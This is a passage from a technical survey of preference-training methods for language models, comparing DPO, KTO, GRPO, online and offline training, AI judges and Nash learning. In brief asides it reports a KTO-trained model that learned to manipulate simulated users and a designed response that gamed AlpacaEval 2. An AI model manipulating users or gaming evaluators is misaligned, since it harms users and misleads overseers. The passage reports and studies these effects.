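Both remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rate more, but it discarded far more data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates fell again when they kept more than about 15%. A third option, training on human-labelled responses from a variety of other models, caused no displacement.

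Filtering by a cruder measure works less well. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed pairs whose two responses had similar probabilities. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this barely changed the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (32.9%, against 32.6% for ordinary DPO). They then used 100 of the removed pairs with their own method, ComPO, which makes many small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which ones make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and moves the model in the average successful direction. This raised the win rate to 35.8%, which suggests that the removed pairs contain useful information that DPO's loss handles badly.

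### Why DPO may favor unrated responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO is inherently more likely than RLHF to favor responses outside the data. The paper proves that any policy RLHF finds from a set of comparisons also minimizes DPO's loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimize DPO's loss.

In one example, the reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives response 3. In the only labeled comparison, response 1 is preferred to response 2. If the new policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probabilities a and b, DPO's loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest whenever b is zero and a is positive. A policy that gives response 1 10% of the time and response 3 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability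 by some factor, and response 3's reference probability is zero.

The second half of the theorem depends on that zero. A language model gives every response some probability, and any policy that does this is RLHF's optimum for the policy's own implicit reward. So RLHF can also reach a bad policy, but only if its reward model overrates a response that nobody compared, as in the earlier example.

DPO and PPO may still differ in which policies they tend to reach. Xu and colleagues compared them in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of these responses from 11% to 23%. PPO kept them rare and found the best policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

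Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe how DPO's probabilities change during training. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, degradation of training into suppressing rejected responses, and dispersion of probability to unseen ones. Their argument starts from how sensitive the loss is to each response's probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 40% and the rejected one 1%, the loss is 40 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen one's. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss's sensitivity to it grows without limit, while its sensitivity to the chosen response's probability approaches zero. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, had made a similar argument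 without experiments.

This imbalance disappears when it is measured in log probabilities, because DPO's loss is equally sensitive to the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, however small either becomes. Yan and colleagues point out that a reward model's loss is equally sensitive to both of its scores, and conclude that reward models don't have the three properties. But DPO's loss is also equally sensitive to both implicit rewards. A more important difference is that a reward model can lower two scores without raising any others, while a policy that lowers two probabilities has to raise others, because probabilities must sum to one.

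Yan and colleagues explain the chosen response's decline more convincingly. The two responses often share words and patterns, so suppressing the rejected one also suppresses the chosen one, as the CHES score implies. In a small simulation, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it to responses that were not in the training data. They acknowledge that the simulation exaggerates the effect, partly because it repeats the same examples far more often than real training does.

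It is less clear which unseen responses gain probability. Yan and colleagues expect it to scatter at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which most of it goes to the response that was already most likely under the policy. Razin and colleagues can predict the gains for single tokens but say they are hard to characterize for longer responses.

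### Pairs sampled from the policy

Sampling both responses from the policy might reduce displacement, since a rejected response that starts with a high probability takes longer to approach zero. Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models, comparing pairs sampled from the policy with pairs from other sources. For the policy's pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight attempts. In the other pairs, the chosen response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one came from a weaker model. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the trained model's answers full marks.

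| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Policy | Policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Policy | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs sampled entirely from the policy gave the best results, and their rejected responses lost probability most slowly. But for the larger model, pairs drawn entirely from outside sources did almost as well.

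In the refusal experiment, by contrast, the pairs also came from the model itself but caused catastrophic displacement, while responses from other models caused none. The results probably differ because of how the researchers selected the pairs. Yan and colleagues used the best and worst of eight attempts and dropped prompts where all the attempts were similar in quality, whereas most pairs in the refusal experiment consisted of two refusals. Two samples from the same model are often alike, so training on a model's own samples may help only when someone also selects pairs that clearly differ.

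### Displacement in recent work

Researchers were still reporting displacement in 2026. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists it among DPO's problems, and *ACPO* (2026) addresses it in models that process images as well as text. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that became less likely during the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three passes.

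There is less evidence about the newest models. Chen and colleagues applied ComPO to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and improved on DPO's win rates, but they report probabilities for individual pairs only for the older Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the KL penalty. This penalty is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · z log z over all responses, where z is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). z log z is lowest at z = 1/e, or about 0.37. When the sum covers every response, lowering z for some raises it for others, and the total is smallest when the policy doesn't change. But Pipano and colleagues proved that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes only the responses in the dataset. The best policy for that objective cuts each of those responses to at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. This shows that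 DPO's loss is compatible with a large fall in these probabilities, but not that training must produce one.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces log z in DPO's loss with (log z)/z. If a chosen response's probability halves, its term is twice as large as DPO's, so further falls raise the loss more. Chosen responses still became less likely, but by less than with DPO. Of those whose probability fell in the first training pass, only 4.21% kept falling in every later pass. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred SquaredPO's summaries to the starting model's 51.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for DPO's.

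The comparison mostly shows that SquaredPO prevented damage, since it never rose above 51.0%, while DPO had reached 51.8% after one pass. SquaredPO's formula may be part of the reason. The function (log z)/z peaks when z is about 2.7, so the loss does not reward making a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely. For a 200-token response, that is only a 0.5% increase per token. The experiment also used β = 0.01, a tenth of DPO's original default, which allows more drift.

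### When a fall is expected

The chosen response's probability sometimes should fall. Suppose the reference policy gives a chosen response 40% of the time, a rejected one 40% and a third 20%, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 3. At β = 1, RLHF's optimal policy lowers the chosen response to about 20%, because the third has a higher reward. But RLHF shifts probability to the third response only after a reward model has scored it, whereas DPO may shift probability to a response without any evidence that it is good.

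*From r to Q* (2024) argues that some decline is to be expected when SFT has used the chosen responses as examples, a common practice that DPO's developers recommend. The argument rests on an identity:

average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the reference policy's responses = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right side is negative whenever the two policies differ. For example, if the reference policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 50% each, and training changes these to 90% and 10%, A's log ratio is 0.59 and B's is −1.61, for an average of −0.51. SFT on the chosen responses should make the reference policy's own responses resemble them, so the chosen responses' average log ratio should also become negative.

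An experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model supported this argument. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO. Without SFT, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero. But the argument concerns only the average, and SFT makes the two sets of responses similar rather than identical. The argument also doesn't establish whether the responses that gain probability are good, and it can't explain the declines that Razin and colleagues found without SFT.

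Moderate declines in the probability of chosen responses can accompany better answers. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a method based on SLiC-HF. They used a separate reward model to compare the answers with those of other chatbots. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability didn't reliably do better, and a curve that rises and then falls fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line. High probabilities went with better recall of facts, and slightly lower ones with more varied output and better answers to new prompts.

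Shi and colleagues suggest two signs that the decline has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in their entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them. Entropy rises while the chosen token is losing its lead, so a later fall may mean that other tokens have overtaken it. The second is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which means more of the output comes from unlikely tokens. These signs are more informative than the chosen response's probability alone, but neither shows whether the tokens that gain are harmful.

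### IPO, SimPO, KTO and reinforcement learning

IPO shares the problem because its loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO both in the one-word experiments and when they tested the CHES score. IPO's finite target can limit the displacement if β is high enough. In the three-token example, the target at β = 1 is a difference of 0.5, where No still has a probability of 51%. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the probability of No would fall to 0.03%.

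SimPO's loss depends on the difference between the average log probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. Lowering both averages by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit such a fall. Razin and colleagues extended their theory to cover SimPO.

Unlike DPO, KTO scores each response separately, and its loss on a good response rises when that response becomes less likely. Displacement is still possible. With β = 0.1 and the reference point z₀ at zero, suppose the log ratio of a good response falls from 0 to −10 and that of a bad one from 0 to −30. KTO's combined loss still drops from 1 to 0.78. If the log ratios were 0 and −20, KTO's loss would be 0.62, while DPO's would be the same in both cases. KTO should therefore resist displacement better than DPO, but Razin and colleagues left KTO for future work.

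In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this effect in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers use for RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

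Deng and colleagues applied a single update for each mathematics question, restarting from the original model every time. The correct answers to some questions gained very little probability or lost some. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. It was most common when the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. When they ignored the wrong answers, the correct ones often gained several times as much. But a model trained this way scored 1.3% lower on average, so the wrong answers were still useful for training. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most harmed the correct answers gave better results than ordinary GRPO in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

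Unlike basic DPO, GRPO keeps sampling from the policy, so a bad response that gains probability is likely to appear in a later round and receive a low reward. This correction may not always be enough, since *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links lazy displacement to training collapse in models that use search tools. The displacement is stronger when wrong answers resemble correct ones, as with DPO, and when the model already gives the wrong answers low probability.

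## What is lost without fresh samples

Unlike basic offline methods, RLHF keeps drawing new responses from the policy during training. These on-policy samples show how far the policy has moved from the reference policy and give the reward model new responses to score. Some online methods also collect new labels for the samples, which standard RLHF doesn't do while it trains the policy.

### Measuring drift

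The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from the policy. *The Importance of Online Data* examines what can go wrong without them. Its central idea is coverage, which is how well the dataset's responses represent those the policy may come to produce. If the dataset's responses come from the reference policy, the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) measures coverage. A ratio of 1,000 means the policy gives some response 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data, so there is little evidence about how good that response is.

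DPO's guarantee requires a limit on this ratio that holds for every possible policy. Since a policy could give any one response every time, the limit must be at least 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest response, which is astronomically large for text. RLHF's guarantee needs a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Under either guarantee, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of C√ε, where C is the relevant limit and ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses.

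An example shows why DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B almost half the time each and response C once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, which is not unusual for a particular 200-token response. All three have a true reward of 0, and β is 0.1. A policy that gives A and B 18.4% of the time each and C the other 63.2% has an implicit reward of −0.1 for both A and B. These rewards are close to the true ones and correctly rank A and B as equal. Since practically every response in the data is A or B, DPO's loss is as low as it can be. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 72, and it would grow without limit as C became rarer.

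RLHF can't drift this far if its reward model's scores stay within a fixed range. The reference policy incurs no KL penalty, and RLHF's optimal policy must do at least as well under the objective, so its penalty can't exceed the average reward it gains. If all scores lie between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, and the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. Developers often keep reward scores in a range by clipping or normalizing them, but DPO's implicit reward has no similar limit.

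This limit is too loose to rule out bad policies. A policy with a KL divergence of 20 from the reference policy can always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million attempts. The theorem compares what each method can guarantee, and RLHF's guarantee is also weak when β is small.

Good coverage doesn't always require the best response to appear in the data. Suppose an answer about sourdough earns one reward point for naming the likely cause and one for giving a way to check it. A quarter of the reference policy's answers do both, a quarter do only the first, a quarter do only the second, and a quarter do neither. The data compare answers that do only one of these things with answers that do neither. If the policy can change its probabilities only through these two features, DPO at β = 1 makes all three kinds in the data less likely and raises the share of answers that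 do both from 25% to 53%. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that such cases exist, so a fall in the chosen responses' probability can be part of an improvement.

The paper also introduces hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which uses fresh samples only to measure drift. HyPO trains on fixed preference pairs with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty, which it estimates from fresh samples that nobody labels or scores. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

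| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's had in similar experiments, so controlling drift recovers only part of what is lost in offline training.

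### How new labels improve coverage

An online method can improve its coverage as it trains, while an offline dataset's coverage stays fixed. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy. A batch of 5,000 pairs sampled from that policy for this prompt contains the best response about 10 times, which is enough for a rough estimate of its reward. If training on that batch raises its probability to 10%, the next 5,000 pairs contain it about 1,000 times. An offline dataset sampled from the reference policy would need about 500,000 pairs to contain it that many times.

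Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem about online DPO. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a labeler compares them, and DPO trains the next policy on the results. C measures how poorly policies within a distance R of the best policy can cover it. In the worst case, any offline learner needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε. Online DPO needs the larger of C log(R/ε) and R²/ε², ignoring smaller factors. With C = 20,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 2 million comparisons offline and about 92,000 online. Both kinds of learner need roughly C comparisons to get started, because the good responses are too rare to learn about before then.

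The offline bound covers every method that learns only from comparisons of the initial policy's responses, including standard RLHF, whose reward model learns from a fixed set of labels. The theorem therefore explains why collecting new labels helps, but not why RLHF might beat DPO when both use the same labels. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy has a simple form based on known features, and that the labeler always reports people's true preferences. If the labeler is a model with different preferences, the policy will learn those instead.

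Carefully chosen offline data can provide some of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues designed a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that makes comparisons as informative as possible. If half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, online DPO gets close to the best policy in two rounds, no matter how poor the initial coverage is. But finding the distribution requires a separate calculation over all possible responses to each prompt, which isn't practical for ordinary text.

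Repeated rounds can weaken the penalty for moving away from the original reference policy, because some methods replace that policy with the latest one after each round. If every round applies the same reward and the same β, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. Suppose two responses are equally common at first and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the better one has a probability of 73% after one round and 99.3% after five. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original reference policy, although this has caused problems in some experiments.

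### The same loss with fixed or fresh responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to explain that gap, used small models that are now dated. Its policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, trained with IPO's loss both online and offline. A "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters labeled the original pairs in place of people. The offline policies trained on those pairs. For the online policies, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged new responses from the current policy.

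Tang and colleagues used four datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Online policies generally won more comparisons at a given KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Tuning doesn't explain the advantage, since they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. They then tested five possible explanations.

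| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Train offline on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement on most datasets |
| Offline data come from a weak policy | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies are poor at classifying pairs | Compare each policy's accuracy with its win rate | Accuracy hardly predicted the win rate |
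| The loss contrasts two responses | Imitate the better response in each pair instead | A gap remained on most datasets |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The test with shuffled data is especially informative because shuffling changes the order of the pairs but not the preference model's labels. In their original order, the recorded pairs reproduce the online run. Slight shuffling did no harm, but complete shuffling removed most of the online run's advantage. This suggests that a pair is most useful when it contains responses the policy would give at that point in training. Offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training begins.

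On the Chatbot Arena data, however, offline training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training. When the policy imitated the better response instead of contrasting the two, shuffled data worked about as well as online data on the other datasets too. The importance of timing therefore depends on both the data and the loss.

Offline policies classified pairs better than online policies but wrote worse responses. They ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies did no better than guessing. An online policy never trains on those pairs, and its own training pairs change as the policy changes, so it has little chance to learn to classify any fixed set well. None of the policies could reliably rank pairs of their own responses.

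### Online and semi-online DPO

Online training doesn't need perfectly fresh samples. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how old the samples were while keeping the source of the labels the same. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used a separate copy of the policy, the sampler, to generate responses. In online DPO, the sampler receives the policy's latest parameters after every update. In offline DPO, it remains the starting model. Semi-online DPO updates it at intervals.

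For mathematics, a program checked each response against a known answer. For chat, a public reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by a version of GPT-4.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
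| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | Not reported | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on both tests. Since the loss and the source of the labels were the same, the rest of the gain came from using more recent samples. Replacing DPO's loss with GRPO's made much less difference. Online DPO did better than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2, but GRPO did better on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO scored 54.3 on Arena-Hard, online DPO 50.4 and offline DPO 38.2.

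Semi-online training can also be faster, because the sampler can generate responses for many updates in parallel. But in the chat experiments, refreshing the sampler only every 100 updates made training too unstable, although the same interval worked well for mathematics.

Online training had side effects. On mathematics problems, keeping the original reference policy increased the risk that responses would become very short and less accurate. Updating the reference policy along with the sampler reduced this risk, contrary to Kim and colleagues' theoretical advice. The policy's choice of next token also became much less varied in every online and semi-online run on mathematics, so online DPO doesn't avoid the loss of variety listed in the 2023 catalogue. Offline DPO showed no such decline, but the researchers measured variety in the sampler's responses, and the sampler in offline DPO was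 the unchanged starting model.

### Comparisons with PPO

Comparisons of offline DPO with PPO also tend to favor online training, but they change the loss, the labels and the samples at the same time. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in every experiment on dialogue and programming tasks, with models of up to 34 billion parameters. They attribute PPO's earlier poor results partly to how researchers had set it up. PPO worked best with large batches, advantages rescaled to a standard range, and a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one.

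Xu and colleagues' most striking result was on CodeContest, a collection of difficult programming problems. With 1,000 programs generated per problem and ten submitted, their PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, while AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%. This shows that PPO can work well on hard tasks, but the two systems differed in too many ways to isolate its effect. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO improved when the responses in the dataset were more like the policy's own, which fits Tang and colleagues' results.

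Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller advantage in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, with PPO beating DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. On these figures, a developer with a poor dataset would gain more from replacing the data than from replacing DPO with PPO.

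### Fresh samples or better labels

Fresh samples help standard RLHF, which is puzzling because its reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO and the samples add no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any. With unlimited computing power, a developer could calculate the best policy for a reward model without drawing any samples.

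The reward model might therefore be responsible for the gain. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) with iterative DPO, which generates and labels new responses in a few large rounds. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and used a larger reward model in place of people. New responses were labeled by an explicit preference model, which is a reward model trained on the same comparisons as DPO. The table shows win rates, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses.

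| Responses | Source of the labels | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original comparisons (DPO) | 63.3% |
| Fixed | Explicit preference model's probabilities | 68.0% |
| Fresh | Implicit reward of a policy | 66.8% |
| Fresh | Explicit preference model | 72.7% |

Zhang and colleagues call the explicit model a key factor in the gap, but fresh samples seem to matter almost as much. Using the explicit model on fixed responses raised the win rate by 4.7 points. Fresh responses raised it by 3.5 points even when a policy's implicit reward supplied the labels. Using both raised it by 9.4 points.

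The method in the second row, DP3O, remains fully offline. It trains an explicit preference model and then uses that model's probabilities as labels for DPO, either alone or mixed with the original labels. If the model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of winning, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.85, instead of continuing to fall as the difference grows. This also addresses the problem of unanimous labels. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it did about as well as iterative DPO, which suggests that offline training can close much of the gap if it has better labels.

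The explicit model's advantage may come partly from being less prone to memorizing its data. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model under similar settings on dialogue pairs with random labels. DPO's policy learned the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. They attribute the difference to the final layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit model and 103 million in the policy. But the rest of the network, with more than a billion parameters, was the same in both, so the explicit model could probably have memorized the labels too with different training.

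*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* offers another reason, based on the idea that judging a response may be easier to learn than writing one. If the reward model finds a simple rule that explains people's choices, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches all the policies the language model can express.

The paper tests this idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both online and offline training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst. Online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all of the preference data or only a fraction of it. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

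Other explanations fit these experiments less well. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that the extra samples simply made optimization easier. Reward models also kept their advantage when all the original comparisons came from the SFT model, which would not be expected if they were better only because they could learn from more varied data. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as larger ones at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task.

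The researchers then looked for tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. One task was to summarize a post in two words, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1%. In the other, the reward was the overlap between a summary and a particular human-written one. A judge would need to know the human summary to score this correctly, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training did not improve results on this task.

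These results support the explanation, but they don't exclude others. A two-word summary also gives an implicit reward fewer tokens to get wrong, which might be why the explicit model loses its advantage. And difficulty in writing doesn't always prevent a policy from learning to judge. In the experiment on routes through networks described earlier, DPO's implicit reward learned to recognize valid routes although its policy never managed to write one.

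The explanations are partly compatible. If judging is easier to learn than writing, an explicit reward model should give better labels, and fresh samples let the policy learn from those labels on the kinds of responses it currently produces. Better labels can't be the whole explanation, because training on shuffled data in Tang and colleagues' experiment and offline training in Lanchantin and colleagues' used the same source of labels as online training and still did worse. The puzzle about information applies only when the reward model learned from the same comparisons as DPO. The program that checked Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics problems had the correct answers, so each new response it checked provided new information.

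### Better pursuit of the same labels

Fresh samples make a policy better at producing whatever the labels reward, including things that people don't want. They would not correct the raters' mistake about rice, and the model trained with KTO learned to manipulate simulated users even though it had fresh samples in every round.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained only on chat prompts. Online DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 62.8%, this time with GPT-4o as the judge, but accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Responses also grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Training on both chat and mathematics avoided the loss, reaching 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Both runs used fresh samples, so the improvement came from also rewarding correct answers.

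Fresh samples can make a policy more vulnerable to bad labels. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after randomly reversing some of the labels. The table shows win rates against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Labels reversed | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 54.2% | 16.8% |

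Iterative DPO did best with clean labels, but when 45% of the labels were reversed, it made the model much worse. The model's win rate fell each round, from 24.4% to 18.7% and then 16.8%. The explicit reward model had learned little from such noisy comparisons, but iterative DPO still treated its choices of the best and worst responses as certain. Offline DPO, trained on the same comparisons, stayed slightly better than the starting model.

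## Methods that change the source of feedback

Training on fresh samples helps a policy fit its labels but doesn't improve the labels, so some successors to RLHF change where the labels come from. Developers have used another language model in place of human raters, a contest between policies in place of individual scores, and automatic checks in place of opinions.

| Method | What goes in | What training optimizes | RLHF problem it reduces | What developers rely on instead |
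|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | Prompts, responses and written principles | The judge's ratings, often through DPO | Costly and inconsistent human labels | The judge, including its biases |
| Nash learning | Comparisons, or a model that predicts them | The chance of beating other policies | One score per response | The comparisons |
| RLVR | Prompts with reference answers or tests | The share of responses that pass | Errors by raters and reward models | The check |

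*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that RLHF needs a separate reward model, which must itself be validated, and that DPO avoids this step. These methods bring it back, because an AI judge, a preference model or a checking program also needs validation.

### AI judges with written principles

An AI judge is a language model that rates responses according to written instructions. The instructions may be a short scoring guide or a longer statement of principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022). Developers use the ratings as rewards or turn them into preference pairs.

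In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe using a language model's ratings to build a fixed preference dataset for two open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They collected responses from 24 models and had a large Qwen3 model rate each one from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Qwen3 assigned to it, so a response with a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5 scored 4.3. They labelled the response with the highest overall score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.

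They also used online DPO with a smaller judge. This judge rated only helpfulness, because the four ratings were highly correlated. That correlation suggests that the separate principles made little difference to how the judge ranked responses. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 12 responses to each of 242,688 prompts, so the judge rated about 2.9 million responses, and the run took less than 12 hours. By comparison, InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses to 33,000 prompts.

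An AI judge can also apply the same instructions every time, while human labelers often disagree with one another. But a consistent judge repeats its mistakes, so collecting more of its labels doesn't correct a bias they all share.

Bias toward longer responses is common. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, found it in the GPT judge they used to build OLMo 3's preference data. In a fifth of the pairs it judged, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs in which the two responses differed by 100 tokens or less.

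*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reviews other weaknesses of language models as judges. One study it cites measured how much judges favor models trained on data from a related model. The effect averaged about 24% when the judge itself had written the data, and 3% to 9% when another model from the same family had. In another study, a model that gave the same specially designed response to every question achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

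Despite these weaknesses, training with AI judges raised both Apertus models' average scores on the developers' own set of benchmarks, from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. The larger model also scored 21.3 points higher on agreement with the Apertus charter, its developers' published statement of principles, even though the judges in this stage used general scoring guides.

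A later stage, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), used the charter itself. A judge reads the model's response together with the charter and writes advice on how to improve it. The model then recalculates the probability of each token in its response with the advice added to the prompt. Training moves the probabilities the model assigns without the advice toward these new ones. Unlike a comparison, advice can identify what is wrong with a response.

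Xu and colleagues included SDPO only in the smaller released model, because it had made the larger one worse at mathematics. They later traced this problem to a configuration error. With the error fixed, SDPO raised the larger model's charter score by 2.4%, far less than DPO with general judges had.

AI feedback may also help simply because the judge is often a stronger model than the one that wrote the SFT examples. A 2024 study cited by Tsai and colleagues found that this difference explained most of the improvement from AI feedback. Imitating GPT-4's answers worked better than the feedback methods the study examined.

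### Nash learning and self-play

An AI judge that gives each response a score can't express preferences that run in a circle, and neither can RLHF's reward model. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a preference model instead. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, this model takes two responses as input and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. Averaging this chance over the responses of two policies gives the probability that one policy beats the other. The goal is a policy π* for which

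P(π* beats π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π

This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose again that 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A. A policy that always gives A loses 73% of its comparisons with one that always gives C. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons with any policy. The equilibrium doesn't depend on which pairs people compared most often, provided the preference model has learned all three percentages. DPO and RLHF instead favored A in the earlier example with few comparisons of A and C.

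Many of these methods use self-play, in which the policy competes against its own current version. In direct Nash optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, a response's reward r is its expected win rate against the current policy's responses. The ideal next policy is

π_next(y|x) = π_now(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x)

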